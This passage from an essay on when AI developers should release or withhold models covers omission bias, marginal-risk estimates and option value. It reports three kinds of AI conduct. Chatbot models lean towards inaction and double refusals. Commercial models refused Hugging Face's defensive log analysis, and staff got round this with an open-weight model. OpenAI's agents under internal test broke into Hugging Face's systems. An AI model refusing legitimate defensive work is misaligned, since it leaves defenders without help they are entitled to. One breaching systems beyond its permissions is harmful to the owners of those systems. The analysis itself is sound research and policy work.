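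Ritov and Baron also studied the effect of missing information. They told the students that only 100 children in 10,000 were susceptible to the side effects, that no test could identify them, and that the flu's death rate was unchanged. The average limit for the students' own child fell to about 4.4, and to 3.2 when they were told that a chemical in the body caused the susceptibility. The students had no reason to lower their limits, because they were still stating the overall vaccine death rate they would accept. Learning of a similar group susceptible to the flu had no significant effect. In a further experiment with 30 students, a risk group for the vaccine made 18 less willing to vaccinate and 3 more willing, while a risk group for the flu moved 8 one way and 10 the other.

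If people who review AI models react in the same way, they will count uncertainty about what attackers might do with a model heavily against release and mostly ignore equal uncertainty about who will go unprotected without it. The students had no way to get the missing information, but a developer often can by testing for longer. A delay may therefore be reasonable, unless no test could answer the question.

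The largest effect came from a fourth experiment, in which 40 students said how many flu deaths would persuade them to vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584. A few very large answers can inflate an average like this, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* challenges the usual interpretation of such studies, questioning both whether refusing a vaccine is an omission and whether the results show a bias. Both objections have some force against the experiments above. A parent who studies the risks and refuses a vaccine has made a deliberate choice, which isn't obviously an omission. And people asked to name the greatest risk they would accept may pick a number well below the break-even point because they want a margin of safety. But this should have lowered the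 limit just as much for the vaccine that sometimes fails, and the students were more tolerant of that one. Caution therefore probably explains only part of the result.

### Blaming others and choosing for oneself

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge John, a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. John wants his opponent to fall ill in every ending, but in some he recommends the dressing and in others he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Sixty-five percent of the students rated silence as less immoral than either version of the recommendation. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet to protect a neighbour, and 68% rated keeping quiet as less bad. Most of those who distinguished between John's speaking and his staying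 silent said that he did more to cause the illness when he spoke.

People might judge action more harshly because they assume that somebody who acts wants the harm more. Spranca and colleagues tested this by rewriting the stories so that John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it unprompted. Of the 35 students who judged the intentions equal in at least one of the rewritten stories, 12 still rated the action as worse. That is a much lower proportion than before, but the rewriting also changed several other details, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of intention alone.

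Later research supports the basic finding. In *Omission bias*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated one of these experiments in a preregistered study with 313 participants, and the result held even when different people judged the action and the inaction. How much more harshly people judge action depends on the wrong. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, about 150 people gave injury an average wrongness score of 20.0 when somebody caused it by acting and 11.8 when somebody let it happen. The gap was much smaller for littering, and for marijuana it could have been due to chance.

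*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average difference between responses to harm by action and harm by inaction was 0.45 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider moderate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, in which case the true average is lower. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

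In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, the effect on decisions was weak. They asked 48 students to rate treating and not treating an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, the student preferred to do nothing, although this was more dangerous. When the two risks were swapped, only 2% preferred treatment. Most students chose the lower risk whichever option offered it. A board whose members resembled them would usually do the same, and the few who preferred inaction would matter mainly when the vote was close.

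The stronger effect on blame matters more afterwards, when outsiders judge the developer's decision. Baron and Ritov found in *Reference points and omission bias* that people always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more severely than an omission that did. The difference shrank or reversed for the better outcome, so when things go well, a developer may also get more credit for releasing a model than for withholding it. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. In the tennis and accident stories, 9 of the 57 students judged the same behaviour more harshly when the intended harm happened. Anyone who reviews a release after an attack should therefore try to reconstruct what the developer knew beforehand.

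### Whether responsibility changes the judgment

A developer has knowledge and power that a passer-by lacks, so people might expect more of it. The evidence on this is mixed. Spranca and colleagues asked their students to consider the infection as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official. The students rated inaction higher than action from all three points of view, by 11, 14 and 23 points on a scale from -100 to 100, and the differences between the roles weren't significant. But Ritov and Baron mention earlier research in which decision makers in a position of responsibility showed a bias towards action.

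If the earlier research applies, people may blame a developer that has promised to protect hospitals about as much for withholding a remedy as for a harmful release. But a physician is also responsible for a patient, and that role didn't remove the preference for inaction in the infection study, so a role alone may not change people's judgment.

People may also choose inaction because they expect less blame for it. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban argue that how people judge others can explain how they choose for themselves. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes the game they used to test this, in which one player divided money with another who had no say. If the first player did nothing, a selfish division took effect, even though a better option was available. Players let this happen more often when a third person could punish them. *Is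 there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* also reports a separate experiment on generosity, which found no preference for inaction in people's choices. The two results are compatible if inaction appeals to people mainly as a way to escape punishment.

The same source describes an experiment by Coffman in which players were punished more for taking money directly from someone than for having an intermediary take it. The intermediary had no choice, so the outcome was the same. A developer could similarly hope to escape blame by letting a partner distribute a model that it would hesitate to publish itself. Reviewers shouldn't be more lenient because a partner was involved, unless the partner really could have refused.

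Outsiders will probably blame a developer more for a harmful release than for an equally harmful delay, but how much this affects the developer's own decision is far less certain. It doesn't follow that developers withhold too much, because investors and customers can punish a company for falling behind its rivals, which favours release. None of the experiments described here asked anyone about releasing an AI model, and students at one American university supplied much of the early evidence.

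### Language models as advisers

A developer who asks a language model for advice on a release may not avoid these human reactions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the dilemmas included whether to report unethical practices at work, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

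A second study with 474 people confirmed this and found another bias. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared in a third study, in which 491 people and the models considered everyday disputes from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues then found that Llama 3.1 showed the biases only in the version its developer had trained further to serve as a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source. As Maier told Dolan, the studies didn't examine whether biased advice changes what people decide.

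*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. To end the deer's suffering, a model should answer "yes" when the question is whether to ask the friend and "no" when it is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times accepts what would have happened anyway, even though the deer is left suffering in the first version and put down in the second.

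Across eight models, the rate of such double refusals averaged 30%, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for one of the Gemma 3 models. Within each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. But a low rate didn't always indicate good judgment, because Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

The 30% figure also overstates how common the problem is in moral dilemmas generally. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario as five different kinds of moral philosopher and kept the scenarios in which the answers conflicted. Random samples from their whole collection averaged about 17%. Release decisions probably resemble the harder cases, since reasonable people disagree about them. Neither research group tested the frontier models of late 2026. Five additional models that Lee and colleagues tried,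 including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%.

Even the format of a question can affect such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to trivial changes such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A developer that consults a model should therefore put the question in several forms, because a recommendation that changes with the labels supports neither choice.

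### The two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have long faced a similar choice. They can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or reject or delay one that would have helped. Both errors can kill, but the victims of the first are easier to find. If a patient collapses after taking a new drug, the medical record names the drug. But when someone dies of a disease while a good drug awaits approval, nobody can say for certain that the drug would have saved that person. Ben's injury would be just as hard to trace to a withheld model.

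This difference affects what a regulator has to fear. Newspapers can interview the family of someone killed by an approved drug, and legislators can summon the official who signed the approval. A regulator that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to demand more evidence than patients would want, even if its staff are unbiased. Patient groups can push the other way when people with a fatal disease know that a promising drug exists. Doctors and patients also rely on the regulator's reputation when they accept a new treatment, so a disaster could make them distrust good drugs too.

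American law also held vaccine manufacturers liable for injuries from the vaccines they made but not for deciding against making one, as Ritov and Baron observed in 1990. In 1987, the only American producer of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of its price to cover legal claims. Courts had also held the producer of the Sabin polio vaccine liable because the vaccine occasionally caused polio. Nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent polio, although Ritov and Baron considered the Sabin vaccine safer overall. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its legal risk by selling a worse vaccine or none.

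How much proof a drug regulator should require depends on the disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of being harmful, and that a further trial would take two years. If the disease is deadly and has no treatment, early approval might save 1,000 lives if the drug works and kill 100 people if it is harmful. The expected result is 400 lives saved and 60 lost, so the regulator should approve the drug. If the disease is mild and a working drug would save only 10 lives, the expected result is 4 saved and 60 lost, so the regulator should wait. A single standard for every drug would be too strict for the first disease or too lax for the second. By the same reasoning, an AI developer shouldn't require the same certainty before every release.

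The comparison with drugs fails in an important respect because a released model can harm third parties such as Anna. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, and they can weigh the danger against their own illness. A dying patient's willingness to take a risk can justify early access to a drug, but a customer's willingness to use a model can't justify the risk to Anna. Also, a drug regulator doesn't sell the drugs it approves, while a developer that judges its own model usually expects to profit from the release.

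### Reversing the default

In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron found that people preferred to do nothing even in scenarios where a change would occur unless somebody stopped it. The launch schedule may therefore influence a developer's decision. A preference for inaction favours withholding a model if it stays inside the company until the board approves its release, but favours releasing it if the launch is already scheduled.

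A reviewer can check for this by writing out the decision twice. In one version the model will remain internal unless the board votes to release it, and in the other the model will go public on Monday unless the board votes to stop it. Everything else stays the same, including the test results, the expected attacks, the clinics that would gain protection and the promises the developer has made to them. The answers can combine in four ways:

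| Vote to release? | Vote to stop the release? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reviewer favours release under either default |
| No | Yes | The reviewer favours withholding under either default |
| No | No | The reviewer accepts whatever would happen without a vote |
| Yes | Yes | The reviewer overrides whatever would happen without a vote |

Asking a reviewer to imagine the opposite default isn't enough. When Lee and colleagues had models answer tentatively, imagine the reversed situation and answer again, the average rate of double refusals rose from 30% to 57%. Their explanation is that a model that commits early may go on to justify its first answer. Asking the models to state a moral principle first reduced the rate to 21%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 14%. Both methods also made the models more likely to intervene in both versions, so some of the improvement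 replaced one inconsistency with another.

Nobody knows whether people would respond to these instructions as the models did, but the safer procedure takes little extra effort. Reviewers should write down what would justify a release before they see either question. A language model should then receive each version in a separate conversation. Human reviewers would remember the first version, so it is better to split them randomly into two groups and give each group one version. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers in the first group vote against releasing the model, and seven out of ten in the second vote against stopping the release. Support for withholding is then 70% in the first group and 30% in the second, although both saw the same evidence. With so few reviewers, chance could account for some of the difference, but the board would have good reason to discuss the case again before deciding.

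A consistent answer can still be wrong, since a company that cares only about revenue could favour release in both versions. The check is also compatible with the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. A developer that schedules a launch and lets it proceed has still released the model, like Quinn's passenger who lets the train run. Someone who thinks that harm from a release needs a stronger justification should therefore demand that justification under both defaults. If they demand it only when the board has to vote for the release, they are responding to how the launch was scheduled rather than to the doctrine.

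## Estimating what release adds and what withholding costs

However a board frames its vote, it needs to know how much harm a release would add and how much good a delay would prevent. Both depend on what people could do without the new model. A criminal who can already break into a clinic would gain little from the new model, as would a technician who already has a good enough tool.

### Measuring the added harm

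*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the estimate of marginal risk into six steps. One of its examples is fake sexual images of real people. The first step is to describe the threat, which here comes from individuals and online groups who make such images of celebrities and of people they know. The second is to assess the existing risk. People have long used Photoshop to make these images, and someone used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 images of women. The third is to assess the existing defences, which include a non-profit organisation that helps websites take down known images.

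In the fourth step, the reviewer looks for evidence of the risk that open models add. Users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and people without technical skill can then use the result, which has already harmed victims. In the fifth step, the reviewer considers how easily society could respond. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them, but websites can still remove the images and the retrained models. Finally, the reviewer writes down the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case.

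They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. But that was in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in the models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A reviewer in late 2026 can't simply reuse their result. Commey recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that models' abilities have changed, though it is weak evidence about open weights because the main model involved was not public.

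Many published warnings skip some of the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models make it worse.

Estimates of added risk often leave the attacker vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The same model could greatly help a lone amateur with a week to spare but be almost useless to a state laboratory, so a single figure for added risk would be wrong for both.

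Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It offers no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, and it omits what is lost by not releasing. A reviewer can partly fix this by putting claimed benefits, such as help for defenders, through the same steps as claimed risks. The reviewer would name the people who would benefit, find out what they use now, and ask for evidence that they would really use the new model.

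### Who would gain an ability they lack

Commey models this comparison mathematically, with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly lack those means, and their number grows as access becomes easier. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often with little money.

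Each group's chance of finding a substitute is constant over time and is written as a rate, λ. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. The rates of independent routes add up, so an adversary who would succeed by theft at a rate of 0.30 and through a rival's release at a rate of 0.65 has a total rate of 0.95. Better protection against theft would lower that total and make withholding more effective.

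The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives the model to everyone in the group, so it makes a difference only to the extent that they would otherwise have gone without. If q is how useful the model is to the group, then:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a usefulness of 1.10 and a rate of 0.95, and defenders a usefulness of 0.95 and a rate of 0.70. After one year, 39% of such adversaries would still lack a substitute, so release adds 1.10 × 0.39, or about 0.43. Half of the defenders would still lack one, so release adds 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.47. The same sum for other dates gives the following results:

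| Time since release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The adversaries gain slightly more at first because the model is more useful to them, but the defenders gain more after about seven months because they are slower to find substitutes. A reviewer who looks only at the first few months could reach a different conclusion from one who looks at two years. The result depends even more on the inputs than on the date. In another of Commey's examples, both groups find the model equally useful, but adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

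If opportunistic adversaries would rarely find a substitute without the release, then release gives them nearly the full usefulness of the model. The defenders' lead over sophisticated adversaries at one year is only about 0.05. If each unit of capability let attackers do as much harm as it let defenders prevent, even a small gain for opportunists would cancel that lead.

But some groups would accomplish more than others with the same capability. Many opportunists would do little with the model, while a defender who protects a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. Defenders working on different programs and in different languages also find flaws that a single large team would miss, and Commey counts this as an additional benefit of wide access. The formula shows who gains the ability, but the reviewer still has to estimate what each group would do with it.

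A substitute also has to be adequate for the particular task. An older model may find software flaws as well as the new one but be unable to carry out a break-in by itself. The older model is then not a substitute for an adversary who wants a model that can break in on its own, even if the two models have similar general test scores.

### Comparing four policies

Commey uses these quantities to compare four ways of handling a finished model. The calculation adds up each policy's benefits over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-off loss for dangers that persist because nobody can recall published weights. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights, but that many opportunists can't or won't. In the baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

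Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across chosen ranges, and counted how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes | 31.3% |
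| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and restricts who may use the model | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares can't be read as probabilities, because nobody has shown that every combination of inputs is equally likely. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

The results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many margins are also small. In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first window is best, it leads the next policy by less than 0.01, while the typical margin across all combinations is 0.227.

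The more useful result is how much each input changes the share for controlled access. That share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It falls from 31.5% to 6.5% between the smallest and largest quarters for the benefits of openness, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries' search for substitutes. Reviewers who spend all their time on how soon a foreign government could copy the model may therefore be studying the less important question, because how many new people would misuse it and how much good wider access would do matter at least as much.

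The benefit estimates are especially doubtful because Commey assumes that benefits increase with openness. The baseline gives controlled access a benefit of 0.08 a year and the two kinds of open weights 0.34 and 0.40. Changing the overall scale changes the size of these differences but not their order. Yet hosted access might do more good than open weights if a model needs constant updates and expert support and few people can run it themselves. Commey also groups a hosted service for millions of customers with a small programme for approved users, so the comparison can't settle whether a developer should open the larger service.

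### When release beats control

In a simpler version of the calculation, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there can be an exact point at which release becomes better than controlled access. Under control, sophisticated adversaries still do some harm once they find substitutes. That harm is λ/(λ + ρ) of what they would do with immediate access, where λ is the rate at which they find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. With Commey's baseline values of λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.35, the fraction is 73%, so control prevents only about a quarter of the harm from this group.

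Now imagine that adversaries could never find a substitute. Release would probably look worse than control, and θ is the size of that disadvantage divided by all the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access. Release is better whenever the share of harm that would happen anyway is larger than θ. The threshold for the adversaries' rate is therefore:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If opportunistic misuse is more serious and θ rises to 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, and release is better only if they would need less than about nine months on average. Release is never better when θ is 1 or more, however quickly adversaries find substitutes, and is always better when θ is zero or less, even if they never find any. More productive defenders usually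 lower the threshold.

This helps show what people disagree about. One opponent of release may think that adversaries are slow, while another may accept that they are fast but worry about amateurs. Evidence about foreign spies could change the first opponent's mind but not the second's.

### What people lose while they wait

The most direct harm from withholding models is weaker defence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, they first tried frontier models through commercial services, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

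The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders at a critical moment, but it is only one case. Nobody compared how well the different models would have done the job or measured how often such refusals happen. The refusals delayed Hugging Face but didn't stop it from responding, because an open substitute was available. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having an approved model ready to run privately when those safeguards block defensive work.

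Withholding weights also hinders research. Some studies of how models work require the weights, and a scientist can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model that the company has since retired. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed. Weights alone aren't enough for some research, such as studies of how bias passes from data to model, which also need the training data.

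The losses from withholding a model, like the harms from releasing it, are measured against what existing tools can already do. Suppose a new model would let clinics prevent 30 break-ins a month, and the tools they already have prevent 20. A four-month delay would then lead to 40 more break-ins, not 120. A developer that measures its model's harms against existing substitutes but its benefits against a world without AI will overstate the case for release.

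Medical benefits are harder to estimate because they take longer. A drug found faster with a model's help still needs trials before it reaches patients. Delaying the model by a month delays the drug by a month only if the drug's progress depended on the model's contribution. The delay is much shorter if trials or manufacturing would have held the drug up anyway.

### Dependence on a few firms

Withholding weights can do harm that doesn't show up in a count of attacks or cures. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that argues for open weights, warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent tools they can't inspect or change if the best models are available only through a few companies. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's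 Qwen models, which suggests how much people do with weights once they have them.

The commentary would permit open models by default and restrict them only if there were convincing evidence of a danger that nobody could reduce at a lower cost. It concedes that open models are easier to misuse, that few firms may be able to afford training them, and that those firms might stop publishing them. It also accepts that governments could require outside tests and a documented decision before release.

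The argument's claim that the best models give bad actors only negligible advantages was tenable in August 2025 but has since become weaker. By February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. This doesn't show that the model would help, but it makes a default of openness harder to defend for the most capable models. The commentary's standard of evidence is also inconsistent, because it requires confident evidence of harm from openness while relying on its own uncertain forecast about dependence.

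Howard (2023) goes further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service. Rich organisations would train their own models, which he thought would cost about $100 million each, and ruthless ones would steal them. Everyone else would have only the restricted service, and Howard believes such an extreme difference in power could destroy society. He would rather regulate dangerous uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

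Howard was mainly arguing against a proposal for governments to license frontier models, but his point about insiders also applies to a company acting alone. A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. If the model speeds up the developer's research, a long delay could increase its lead over everyone else. Selling hosted access reduces this advantage, but the developer still sets the rules for access.

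Open weights wouldn't remove the imbalance either. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they would do much to reduce concentration among the firms that supply chips and computing. Commey reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it, so a small clinic that had the weights couldn't use them. Commey also points out that release can narrow the gap between strong and weak while increasing the total amount of dangerous capability.

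Howard is probably right that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. His argument is weakest where a few outsiders could do enormous damage before any defence is ready, as when attackers injure many patients before the clinics have installed a repair. It is strongest where the company or its government might misuse power, because the public can't rely on either to report it.

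A developer's own interests can bias these estimates. A company that sells access to a closed model collects the income but doesn't bear the losses from attacks that defenders could have stopped if they had the model, so it may withhold too much. Another company may publish weights to weaken a competitor's product, while misuse harms other people. A board should therefore list the company's gains separately from the public's, so that it doesn't count income as a benefit of safety or openness.

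### Bostrom's argument about delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the largest claim about the harm of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing but might also kill everyone. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without such AI everyone now alive will eventually die too.

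He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that success would give them the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. Launching at once increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where risk is the chance that launching kills everyone. That risk could therefore be as high as 97%. The result depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be about 33%.

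Bostrom thinks developers should sometimes wait. When he assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay is short if safety work is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the pace is in between. He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Good tests improve this plan if the people in charge are willing to adjust the length of the pause based on the results.

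The calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only people who are already alive, and when he presented the paper online he stressed that choosing the best date overall would involve other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose expected benefit is used to justify the risk, but at 58 he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. A critic in an online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery comparison in support of acceleration, although the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems.

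Bostrom's calculation leaves out important factors. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which his calculation does not count as a loss. A developer that launched a system that could cause extinction would be deciding for billions of people who had never agreed to the risk, whereas a surgical patient decides for himself. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

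Ordinary releases involve neither extinction nor immortality on this scale, so his figures don't apply to them. A model that finds software flaws wouldn't prevent most of the 170,000 daily deaths, and delaying it forgoes only what that particular model would have achieved. His reasoning about when to stop waiting is more useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of delay lets through 10 break-ins that the model would have prevented. The first month of extra testing leads to safeguards that prevent 40 break-ins, the second adds safeguards that prevent 15 more, and the third adds 5. The developer should wait two months, because a third month would let through 10 break-ins to prevent 5.

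### "Someone else will release it"

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival would soon offer the same thing. A reviewer can check parts of this claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. Zhang cites an older estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, of six months to a year for open models more generally.

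Price matters as well as ability. The British institute estimated that running a long simulated attack at advertised prices would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Commey warns that the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks, and that the lag between two release dates doesn't measure how long a particular criminal or clinic needs to obtain and use a substitute. The institute measured the lag from the closed model's release, but a model that stays inside the company may keep its lead longer because rivals can't train imitations on its answers.

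A release still adds some harm even if a rival would soon release an equivalent open model. In the earlier example, a new model led to 10 more break-ins a year than last year's model did. If the rival's model would appear in five months, releasing now adds about 4 break-ins instead of 10. The benefits shrink in the same way, because defenders would also have had the rival's model in five months, so a developer that adjusts its estimate of the harm should adjust its estimate of the benefit too. The balance between harm and benefit reverses only if attackers and defenders differ in how quickly they could use the rival's model, or if the developer's release affects what the rival does.

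OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, shows how difficult it can be to judge what a release adds, even when substitutes exist. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than closed models, including its own GPT-5. Zhang reports that the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. These results suggest that gpt-oss added little, but OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing it could add new biological capabilities, because similar scores on one test don't make two models interchangeable.

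Rivals also make mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but each might misjudge it. If the action is harmful and each of N members has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

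P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as one historical example, though they leave open whether publishing its mechanism did more harm than good. Four governments had apparently kept the mechanism secret until the staff of an American magazine worked it out and published it.

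The same figures show that withholding can prevent harm even when a developer has rivals. If the developer holds back, the chance that at least one of its four rivals wrongly releases is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. In this example, nobody else releases in about two cases out of three, and the developer's restraint prevents the harm entirely. With nineteen rivals, the chance of a release would be 86%, and the developer would have much better reason to expect one.

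Real developers use similar methods and tests, so they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it, which would bring the 41% closer to 10%. They also want revenue, which raises each one's chance of releasing when it shouldn't. The formula is most useful as a warning to whichever developer is about to go first. If four competent rivals have similar models and haven't released them, the fifth should ask whether they know something it has missed. The rivals may have held back only because their products weren't ready, in which case their delay is weak evidence about safety. In one version of the calculation by Bostrom and colleagues, four independent decision makers should each require the expected benefit to exceed zero by one standard deviation of their usual error.

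Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If all five developers had to approve a beneficial release and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend adjusting for it too. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without permission usually do more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a good reason not to give every rival a veto over a useful tool. It is less reassuring about open weights, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of strangers have copied, whereas people could abandon most of history's bad experiments.

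## Checking whether the decision can be undone

Estimates of harm and benefit will often be wrong, so a reviewer also needs to know whether the developer could correct a mistake. If a hosted model turns out to help too many intruders, the developer can switch it off, but it can't do that once strangers have downloaded the weights. A developer that withholds a model can still release it next month, but some harm from the delay can be permanent, such as the death of a patient the model could have helped.

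### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) both considered projects that destroy something nobody can rebuild. Henry's example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He argued that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

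The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information. An owner who keeps the forest for now can still clear it later, but clearing it can't be undone. Comparing the average values of the two uses leaves out the benefit of learning what the forest is worth before deciding. This benefit is the option value of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value.

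Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Some economists later doubted that it extends to choices of degree, such as how many users to admit. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does, and that real exceptions are rare.

Imagine, with invented figures, a model that people will use for two periods of equal length. There is a 70% chance that releasing it does more good than harm, for a gain of 10 in each period. There is a 30% chance that it does more harm than good, for a loss of 15 in each period. The average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5 a period. The developer has four possible courses:

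| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release irreversibly now | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 7 | 7 |
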